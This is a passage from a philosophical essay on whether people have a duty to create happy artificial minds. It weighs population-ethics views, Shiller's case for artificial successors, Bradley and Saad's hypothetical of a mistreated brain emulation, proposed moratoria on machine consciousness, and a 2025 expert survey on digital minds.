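Chappell's explanation of why we needn't have children is that it would demand too much of us. That explanation weakens as creating new beings gets cheaper. Suppose that paying to create an artificial mind with 8 units of wellbeing lowers your own wellbeing by 0.01 units. Giving your own loss triple weight was enough to excuse the parents in the earlier example, but it would not excuse you. A prerogative would have to multiply your loss by 800. You couldn't appeal to sovereignty over your body either, since you would only have to pay a small bill.

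Someone who accepts Chappell's view still has two replies. One is that the losses add up. Creating 1,000 minds loses you 10 units, and there is always another mind to create. Many people think a duty to give to charity stops once you have given up enough in total, and a duty to create could stop in the same way. This limit would protect individuals from ruin, but each would still have to create a great many minds, and a government or large company could create far more.

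The other reply is that artificial minds are cheap to create but keep costing money, since they need electricity and hardware for as long as they live. Their creators would presumably be responsible for that expense. Shulman and Bostrom, however, expect economic pressure to favour erasing "obsolete" minds often and running newer ones on the same machines. If dying early is a serious loss for a mind that could have lived for centuries, creators who want to avoid causing it will have to pay for much longer lives. Each mind would then cost more, but it may still cost far less than a child.

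### Ways to resist the numbers

We could let each additional mind count for less than the one before. Suppose the first counts in full and each later one counts for 90% as much as the last. However many minds we create with 8 units each, their total value will never exceed 8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 80, so they can never outweigh the existing person's 80 units. But the result depends heavily on the rate. If each mind counts for 99% as much as the one before, the limit is 800, and eleven minds are enough to outweigh the existing person.

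Limiting the value of happiness is harder to defend when some of the minds are miserable. It would be monstrous to say that the ten-thousandth mind's suffering hardly matters because so many others suffer too. But if we limit only the value of happiness, adding more minds in the same proportions can turn a good outcome into a bad one. Suppose happiness can contribute at most 1,000 units, and we create 10,000 minds, of whom 9,900 have a welfare of 8 and 100 have a welfare of −8. The happiness counts for 1,000 and the misery for −800, so the result is worth 200. If we create 20,000 minds in the same proportions, each has the same chance of a happy life as before. But the happiness still counts for 1,000 while the misery counts for −1,600, so the result is worth −600. Diminishing weight also makes the value of a new mind depend on how many others there are, including any in distant galaxies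 that it will never meet.

Another approach gives existing people a protected share. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Human beings get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and human beings get 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to human beings, giving all of them to happy artificial minds, and giving 99.99% to the artificial minds and 0.01% to human beings. A total utilitarian should find the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary human beings might find it at least 90% as good as the first, because artificial minds would make the economy so much richer. If output grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would still be 100 times what humanity has now. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that,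 on the total view, it doesn't matter where or when welfare occurs. The total view could therefore be given influence mostly over distant galaxies in the far future, and human beings could keep more of what is nearby.

This is an attractive bargain if the growth happens. But it concedes nearly everything the total view requires, and someone who accepts the asymmetry has no principled reason to agree. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it partly as a hedge against moral error and partly as practical politics. It also covers only how to divide resources, so it doesn't establish a duty to create the super-beneficiaries.

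Frick's theory offers a simpler limit. We must make sure that any minds we create have lives worth living, but the 80,000 units give us no reason to create them. Once the minds exist, however, the asymmetry no longer gives us a ground for ignoring their happiness. If we could then spend the resources on either 80 more units for a human being or one more unit for each of the 10,000 minds, the minds would gain 10,000 units in total. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a universal basic income, in which a fund of £20 billion a year pays £20,000 each to a million people. If 99 million artificial minds joined with an equal claim, everyone would get £200, which might be enough to run a machine but not to keep a person alive.

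Nicholas Agar argues from this kind of prospect that we have a moral reason, at least as humans, not to create beings whose claims would dominate ours. Shulman and Bostrom mostly look for rules that would make creation manageable. They imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If such limits would be fair to human parents, similar ones could be fair to artificial minds that copy themselves. These limits are hard to reconcile with a strong duty to create as many happy minds as possible, but they are consistent with a duty to treat the minds we make well.

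### Counting copies

The 10,000 minds in the example might all be copies running the same program. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. In later propositions they suggest, very tentatively, that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. If they are right, the copies have 80,000 units between them, however many persons they count as.

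If identical runs add nothing, the copies together have only 8 units, and even the total view favours the existing person with 80. But an engineer could get around this by making each copy slightly different, and it would be strange if trivial differences raised the total from 8 to 80,000. The doubling principle also has odd results, since a company that ran its minds on a second machine as a backup would double their total happiness, or their total pain if they were suffering.

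If a copy is another instance of the same person, copying an existing artificial mind would not create anyone new. It would give an existing being more good experiences, and person-affecting theories, which count only the welfare of people who exist anyway, would count all of them. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about speed. If we run an existing mind a thousand times faster, the extra years go to someone who already exists, so person-affecting theories must give those years weight. The asymmetry could therefore rule out a duty to create 10,000 new minds without ruling out the claims of one existing mind that could use as many resources. The copies would probably not remain one person for long, though, since their experiences would diverge.

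Views that assess value life by life depend especially on where one life ends and another begins. With a critical level of 10, a single long-lived mind with 80,000 units of welfare is worth 79,990, while 10,000 short-lived minds with 8 units each are worth −20,000. If a company regularly replaces its minds with updated versions, the verdict depends on whether an update continues a life or ends it. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Leonard Dung and Christopher Register favour a view on which an AI system's identity depends on attitudes. On such a view, there might be no answer to how many minds a company had made until we knew the relevant attitudes.

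Forecasters must choose how to count artificial minds. Shiller describes a single model on one cluster of chips that might converse as a hundred different virtual friends. He would count a hundred minds, because that is how many the users meet. He also considers counting computations, which avoids the need to tell individuals apart, or welfare, which requires guesses about how future systems will work. Counting by what users see makes sense for predicting how many AI companions society will have, but it is a poor basis for a duty to create, because we can't infer from the number of conversations how many beings, if any, benefit from them.

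### Choosing our successors

So far the choice has been between creating artificial minds and helping people who already exist. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued from a different choice. If we are going to have descendants anyway, we can ask what kind of beings they should be. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish.
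2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human shortcomings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that we can't fulfil.
3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Artificial creatures could then have much better lives than human beings, and use resources more efficiently.
5. So once we can make them, we should let the human race die out and devote its resources to them.

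Under Shiller's proposal, each human generation could be smaller than the last, without anyone being killed or forced to remain childless. He leaves open whether we would be obliged to replace ourselves, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

Shiller supports premise 3 by comparing it with a principle few people reject, that we shouldn't gain a little for ourselves if future generations would lose far more. The principle forbids making people worse off, while premise 3 tells us to make them better off, but Shiller sees no reason why this difference should matter when our choice changes who will exist. In that case, violating either one makes no particular future person worse off, and we can only compare how well off different sets of people would be. He adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects does some harm, so if benefits to future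 generations couldn't balance harms to them, we could hardly do anything.

People who think Eve's happiness is no reason to create her can accept much of this argument. It compares one set of future people with another, so it needs a reason to select the better-off set, not a reason to create anyone. Frick's Selection Requirement provides such a reason, and Aaron also combines the asymmetry with a reason to choose the better of two good lives. Three possible futures show how much of the argument a reason to select can support.

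| Future | Population | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 billion | 60 |
| Artificial, same size | 1 billion | 90 |
| Artificial, larger | 100 billion | 60 |

A reason to select favours the second future over the first, because the people in it are better off. It doesn't favour the third over the first, since nobody in the third has a better life. To prefer the third, we would need a reason to create additional happy beings. Shiller's claim that artificial creatures would make our resources go further therefore helps an asymmetry theorist only if we use the saved resources to improve each life rather than to create more lives.

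A reason to select also doesn't imply that we must have successors, and it applies only if human and artificial descendants are alternatives. If there is room for both, a couple who have a human child haven't chosen the worse of two options. Shiller can reply that resources are finite, so whatever a human child uses could have supported an artificial one. This reply is stronger on a crowded planet than in the rich future Shulman and Bostrom describe, where a tiny fraction of the resources would be enough for everyone now alive.

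One of the three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections give our lives depth, and that a life without obstacles would be happy but meaningless. He agrees that obstacles can be valuable but thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have just the right amount of misery. If some imperfection is good, designers can include it.

Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that "were not created to be easy to fix". He adds that even improved humans would need food and space. This second point is again about efficiency, so it has less force for someone who sees no value in greater numbers.

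The third objection is that human beings add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small communities would be enough to preserve the human species if it is worth preserving. This partly answers Frick's claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake. But Frick also values human traditions and sciences, which small communities might not be able to keep up unless the artificial successors continued them.

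Premise 3 doesn't apply if the loss is large, and this condition may cause more trouble than any of these. Many people would regard having no human children or grandchildren as one of the greatest losses they could suffer. Shiller points out that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants for company, but company is only part of what they would lose.

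Premise 2 is doubtful as well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to make them safe and also avoid mistreating them. Making them reliably kind may therefore be harder than Shiller assumes.

Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious affects the case for replacing humans differently from the case for mass creation. Suppose that human lives would have a welfare level of 60, that artificial lives would have a level of 90 if the machines are conscious, and that a future of unconscious machines would be worth nothing. If the two populations would be the same size, replacing ourselves has the higher expected value only if we are more than two-thirds confident that the machines would be conscious. Large numbers can't make up for a low probability here, because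 only one artificial life would replace each human life. Waiting would usually be wiser than replacing ourselves on weaker evidence, since extinction is hard to undo.

Shiller acknowledges that his paper can also be read as a reductio, an argument that discredits its premises by showing what follows from them. He thinks sceptics should say which premise they reject. They might hold that artificial minds are impossible or that we could never know we had made one, that something about humanity can't be replaced, or that we owe future generations very little. A less drastic response is to accept that we should do a lot for future generations but deny that giving up human descendants meets the argument's condition that the sacrifice be small.

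### Rules for people who make minds

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, proposed seven principles that combine several of these ideas. Briefly put, they are:

1. What a mind is made of has no moral significance if it makes no difference to the mind's functioning or consciousness.
2. The interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new beings, but once a new being exists, its interests count too.
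3. It is generally unethical to create a person whose life we expect not to be worth living.
4. How a being came into existence doesn't affect its moral status.
5. Creators have a pro tanto reason to select, from the beings they could create, the one whose life they expect to be best.
6. Creators must make fair provision for those they create.
7. Creators share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they control what kind of beings they create.

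None of the seven principles gives anyone a reason to create a mind because it would be happy. The third and fifth together closely resemble Frick's Threshold and Selection Requirements. On the second principle, which goes further, we ought not to create beings if we expect them to harm the interests of existing persons. In the example with 10,000 minds, this would count against creating them if doing so deprived the existing person of 80 units. It would also count against replacing humanity if existing people didn't want to be the last.

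Bostrom and Shulman's later propositions are more favorable to creation. They include the claim that superintelligent digital minds should be brought into existence and allowed to thrive, as one of several values that a good future should satisfy together. Bostrom and Shulman don't specify how many such minds there should be or whether their happiness is the reason for creating them. They also propose that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, and that if a mind can evaluate its own creation, we should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of having been created.

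Bostrom and Shulman also want us to avoid making minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist, because designers could engineer their consent. This complicates theories on which creating Zeke is wrong because of the complaint he could make. If his designers had made him grateful for his 60 years of suffering, he wouldn't complain, but creating him would still seem wrong. A complaint theorist can answer that what matters is whether Zeke would be entitled to complain, whatever his designers had made him feel.

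## Reasons not to create artificial minds

Someone who thinks a mind's happiness would be a reason to create it might still think we shouldn't create artificial minds, or at least not yet. The minds might use too many resources, creating them might require us to mistreat them, or we might know too little about whether their lives would be good.

### What the minds would use up

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, concludes that, all things considered, we ought not to create AI super-beneficiaries, because they would endanger both humanity and themselves. Conklin grants that we may have pro tanto obligations to create them on a utilitarian view, though probably not on a Kantian one.

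Conklin models this argument on a case for having fewer children. Hickey, Rieder and Earl argued in 2016 that climate change threatens humanity's survival, and that lowering birth rates without coercion is one of the most effective ways to reduce the threat in the time we have. Conklin classes this as an optimistic kind of anti-natalism. It doesn't imply that people are too wicked to exist or that life is too painful, only that there should be fewer of us until our numbers are sustainable. Applied to artificial minds, the argument goes roughly like this:

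1. Making and running artificial minds takes a lot of energy and rare earth metals, and it pollutes soil and water.
2. If we had to create ever more of them, we would have to mine faster and would make climate change worse.
3. The metals are finite, and we wouldn't recycle enough of them to replace hardware as it wore out, so the minds would eventually die.
4. Climate disasters would threaten the minds as well as us, because they would depend on computers and power grids that are fragile and hard to move.
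5. Our obligation to avoid these dangers is weightier than our obligation to create the minds.
6. So, all things considered, we ought not to create them, though perhaps only temporarily.

The third premise supports less than Conklin needs. Conklin says that even a stable population of artificial minds would run out of materials, only more slowly. This limits how many minds can live, but it doesn't show that creating them would be a mistake. A mind that flourished for 200 years until its hardware failed would have had a good life. The evidence about recycling is also weak. Conklin points out that we struggle to recycle even glass, but new glass is cheap, so we have little to gain from recycling it. We would have much more to gain from recovering scarce metals needed to keep valued minds alive.

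The premises about climate support a limit on emissions, and such a limit could even favour artificial minds. Suppose the climate can tolerate another 1,000 units of emissions, and that a human life causes 10 units while an equally good artificial life causes 1. We could then add 100 human lives or 1,000 artificial ones. If super-beneficiaries are that efficient, we have a climate-based reason to create them instead of having human children. Conklin could reply that today's computers are nowhere near that efficient, but this is a reason to wait until they are.

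The fifth premise is hard to combine with the utilitarian view behind the obligation to create new beings. On that view, humanity's survival matters only because of the welfare it makes possible, so enough artificial happiness could outweigh its loss. Conklin's model assumes a moral imperative for humanity to survive, which someone could base on Frick's claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Without such an imperative, a total utilitarian can accept everything Conklin says about the dangers and conclude only that we should create artificial minds slowly enough to avoid them.

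### Making a mind for use

Bradley and Saad object to how people would have to make artificial minds, even if resources were plentiful. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a whole-brain emulation, which is a computer system that reproduces the causal structure of a brain. Her designers have combined scans from thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of processing before she can think coherently. The company then spends about 10 million years of her subjective time making her safe and useful. It erases her memories, deceives her about where she is and alters her values. After a further 10 billion subjective years of tests on copies of her, it sells her labour to the public.

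Bradley and Saad use this example to illustrate ten wrongs that developers could easily commit in making such a mind safe, not to forecast what will happen. The first wrong is creating Emma at all. You needn't be an anti-natalist to agree with them about this, because they list six ways in which creating Emma differs from having a child. The table lists these differences and adds what would happen to each if someone created her for her own sake.

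| How creating Emma differs from having a child | If someone created her for her own sake |
|---|---|
| OpenMind wants to use her and has no plan to love her or make her happy for her sake. | The difference disappears. |
| It can foresee that it will harm her, and mostly not for her benefit. | It remains if other people's safety still requires the same training. |
| Her training lasts so long that the harms far exceed those in a typical human life. | It remains unless training becomes shorter or gentler. |
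| It may have to create and destroy many unsafe versions of her first. | It remains unless the method changes. |
| A company has no welfare, so creating her doesn't enrich its life as a child can enrich a parent's. | It disappears if a person creates her, but not if a company does. |
| The freedom to have children doesn't cover creating her, because she would be dangerous and her creators would have to restrict her own freedom to reproduce. | It remains. |

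Better motives would therefore remove at most two of the differences. This matters for the supposed duty to create, because people who made minds out of concern for the minds' happiness might still have to use OpenMind's methods. But if the methods improved, most of the objection would disappear, even for a company that wanted to make money.

OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on balance, and that she would never have existed without the harsh training. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay to make such lives good, since most people buy cheap meat from animals whose suffering was not offset by a happy life. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. But the colleague would have existed without the punch. If Emma could exist only through harsh training, her case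 is more like the non-identity case, and anyone who thinks the goods in a life can offset its evils might accept the training on her behalf.

Bradley and Saad's better reply is that the final Emma's pleasure does not benefit the versions OpenMind deleted on the way to creating her. Those versions are like the 10 miserable children among the 1,000 births, except that here the miserable might greatly outnumber the happy.

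The company could also try to make Emma glad to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose designers gave it a joyful desire to plunge into the Sun. Some philosophers think it is permissible to create willing servants, though Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could build Emma with such values from the start. Training would have to instil them, and she couldn't have consented in advance to the training that made her willing.

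### Not knowing what we have made

Parents can be sure that their child will be sentient, and they have some idea what a human life is like. People who make an artificial mind might not know whether it has experiences or, if it does, whether those experiences are good.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) surveys the disagreement about whether machines could be conscious. Some theorists think running the right computations is enough, whatever the hardware. Others, such as Anil Seth, think consciousness requires life. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues derived fourteen indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. They found no AI system with more than a few of the indicators, but thought engineers could probably build most of them into a system with existing techniques. That conclusion assumes that the right computations are enough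 for consciousness.

It may be even harder to find out whether a conscious machine has a good life. Conklin points out that animals evolved pain to signal damage to their bodies. A mind spread across millions of devices, with backups, might have no use for pain. But developers often train AI systems with rewards, and Conklin thinks a system could come to feel something like pleasure in response.

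Bradley and Saad add that artificial minds might suffer "alien harms", which we can't undergo or even imagine. They describe a trade-off. The more a mind resembles ours, the more likely it is to have moral status, but the better we know what would hurt it. The less it resembles ours, the more likely we are to harm it without realising. We can't rely on a mind's maker to find out what hurts it either, because a company has more to gain from preventing the appearance of suffering than from preventing suffering.

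Uncertainty about whether a life would be good affects the theories differently. Suppose that a mind, if sentient, would have a 90% chance of a life at welfare level 10 and a 10% chance of a miserable one. The table shows the expected value of creating it when the miserable life is at welfare level −10 and when it is at −100.

| View | Misery at −10 | Misery at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
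| Weak asymmetry, with happiness at one fifth weight | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 | 1.8 − 10 = −8.2 |
| Asymmetry, if happiness can offset misery but not outweigh it | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Asymmetry, if happiness can't offset misery | −1 | −10 |

With misery at −10, the total view clearly favours creating the mind. The weak asymmetry barely favours it, and would count against it if happiness had less than one ninth the weight of misery. Neither version of the asymmetry gives us a reason to create the mind, and the version on which happiness can't offset misery gives us a reason not to. But with misery at −100, every view in the table counts against creation. We can therefore conclude little from a 10% risk until we know how bad the misery would be. A designer who removed the natural limits on pleasure might also remove the limits on pain.

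Uncertainty about sentience only shrinks these values, as in the example with 10,000 minds, so it can't by itself turn a reason to create into a reason not to. It matters when we compare the mind's welfare with something certain, such as the cost of electricity or a company's profits. With a 1% chance of sentience, the strictest version of the asymmetry gives one mind a value of −0.01 and a million minds a total of −10,000. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as ours would mean her treatment needs a justification, because it would last for so many lifetimes.

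Copying also changes how the risk is distributed. If 1,000 children each have an independent 10% risk of misery, about 100 of them will probably be miserable. If we run 1,000 copies of one program and any misery would come from its design, there is a 90% chance that none will be miserable and a 10% chance that all will. The expected value is the same in both cases, but with the copies we could run one first and see how it fares before deciding whether to run the other 999. This would require a reliable test of welfare, so even supporters of mass creation have a reason to develop one before they start.

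### Proposals to wait

Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that we should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could bring what he calls an "explosion of negative phenomenology", in which vast numbers of beings have experiences they would avoid if they could. We can't yet calculate how likely this is, and it might be irreversible. He adds that anyone who wants to prevent such an explosion should also want us to learn more about consciousness and suffering.

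Metzinger thinks evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering, among animals. He would lift his proposed ban early or extend it depending on what researchers learned. To guide them, he proposes four conditions that any being must meet to suffer. One is consciousness, and another is a model of itself that makes it experience the suffering as its own. If engineers could block any one of the four, the system couldn't suffer. If they could do this without preventing pleasure, Metzinger's argument would give us no reason to ban those systems.

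Metzinger assumes that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. A defender of the total view could reply that a chance of enormous happiness is a good reason to take the risk. But the total view doesn't rule out a temporary ban. If artificial minds could flourish in steady numbers for a million years, a delay of thirty years would lose only 0.003% of their happiness. Even a very small improvement in the chance that their lives go well would make up for that loss. Defenders of the total view have much more reason to oppose a ban that might become permanent.

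According to *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), Metzinger's argument is unsound because it rests on a category error. If the error is thinking that machines are the kind of thing that can suffer, a ban would be unnecessary. But then machines presumably could not enjoy anything either, so there would be no duty to create happy ones.

Butlin and Lappas reject the ban for a more practical reason, which is that companies could create conscious systems by accident while trying to make more capable ones. They mention Perceiver, an AI design that unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", which one leading theory takes to be the basis of consciousness. If researchers knew what consciousness requires, they could help companies avoid creating it. Butlin and Lappas therefore propose five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily:

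1. Give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems or explains the benefits and risks of AI consciousness.
2. Develop conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to those aims, and only with effective safeguards against suffering.
3. Proceed gradually, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge, but keep it from irresponsible people who could use it to create conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm.
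5. Avoid overconfident or misleading claims about consciousness.

The second principle rules out creating a mind just because it would be happy. Butlin and Lappas think that an organisation that accidentally makes a conscious system should generally pause its work when it finds out, and not deploy the system. They consider large-scale deployment of such systems very unlikely to be justified, since it would require compelling evidence of enormous benefits. They reject a ban on research but come close to supporting a temporary ban on mass creation. They offer the principles only for the current phase of AI development and accept that creating conscious systems for other purposes might later become permissible.

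Bradley and Saad suggest a global moratorium on more advanced AI systems until we have an adequate plan for making them safe and treating them well, but they admit that this may be unrealistic. A milder proposal is a tax that rises with the number of signs of moral status a system shows and with how badly its users would be treating it if it had that status. A company would pay most for abusing the systems most likely to matter morally, and could lower its bill by treating them better or by building systems that show fewer of the signs.

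### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* gives some idea of how urgent these questions might be. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experiences, and asked only about digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human.

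The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The table shows the median probability that someone will have created one by each date.

| By 2025 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Participants also considered what would happen if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecasts suggested that, within five years, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. That would leave little time to correct mistakes about how to treat them.

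Participants predicted the total welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The mean was 4.4, and 20% of those who answered expected the total to be negative. Optimists thought companies might find happy minds more productive or easier to sell, while pessimists worried about painful training, neglect and dull work.

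Participants disagreed about what share of digital minds people would create on purpose. The median estimate was 37%, but many answers were close to 0% or 100%. If most digital minds arise by accident, we will less often decide whether to create a particular happy mind and more often decide how much risk of creating minds to accept.

Of the 65 people who assessed a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, only 8 thought it would be bad. The mean rating was 5.1, where 7 meant definitely good, though respondents were asked to ignore whether the moratorium could be enforced. On average they favoured waiting, even though those who forecast the minds' welfare leaned slightly towards expecting it to be positive. These answers are consistent if waiting does little harm and improves the minds' prospects.

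The participants also gave reasons against a moratorium. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so digital minds might arrive suddenly afterwards, in much larger numbers and before institutions were ready. We would lose the chance to learn from a few early minds while the stakes were low. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which would be a major loss if the existence of such minds would be very good.

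Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. But they cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) of AI researchers and the US public. The median respondent in each group gave AI systems a 50% chance of developing subjective experience by 2050.

### Whether the objections prove too much

Parents also risk creating someone miserable, and they can't ask for consent either. *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Chomanski 2021) examines three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI and concludes that each implies that having children is morally problematic at best. Metzinger's argument seems open to the same objection, since every birth risks adding to the total amount of suffering. He could answer that one birth can't cause an explosion of suffering.

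Someone who opposes creating artificial minds but not having children could also point out that most children grow up glad to exist, without being deceived into it, so parents can reasonably expect this of their own children. We can't yet expect it of an artificial mind. This reply adapts Shiffrin's argument about consent so that it applies to machines but not to children. However, it depends on our present ignorance. If researchers showed that a certain kind of mind was less likely to be miserable than a human child, people who think that we may have children could no longer cite the risk to that mind as a reason not to create it.

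Chomanski also thinks anti-natalists could permit some conscious machines. Benatar's objection to creating humans wouldn't apply to a mind that never felt pain.

Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, uses the possibility of artificial minds to argue against anti-natalists. Shiller argued that humanity should eventually give way to better artificial minds. If he is right, we may be obligated not to let ourselves go extinct before those minds exist, and some people would have to keep having children until then. Gould thinks anti-natalists should revise their best-known arguments because these concern minds like ours.

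Lougheed (2023), in *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism*, replies that Gould has misunderstood Benatar, who holds that any harm at all rules out creating someone. On this view, the happiness of future minds can't justify creating human beings who will suffer today.

Lougheed's reply works if Benatar is right that goods can't make up for harms, but Mogensen's example of Davina gave us a reason to doubt that. Even if goods can make up for harms, Gould still has to show that we have a reason to create the future minds. Benatar would deny this because he doesn't count even a painless life as a benefit, and defenders of the procreation asymmetry would deny it too. Gould's challenge is therefore most persuasive to people who already think we have a reason to create happy beings, and few of them are likely to be anti-natalists.
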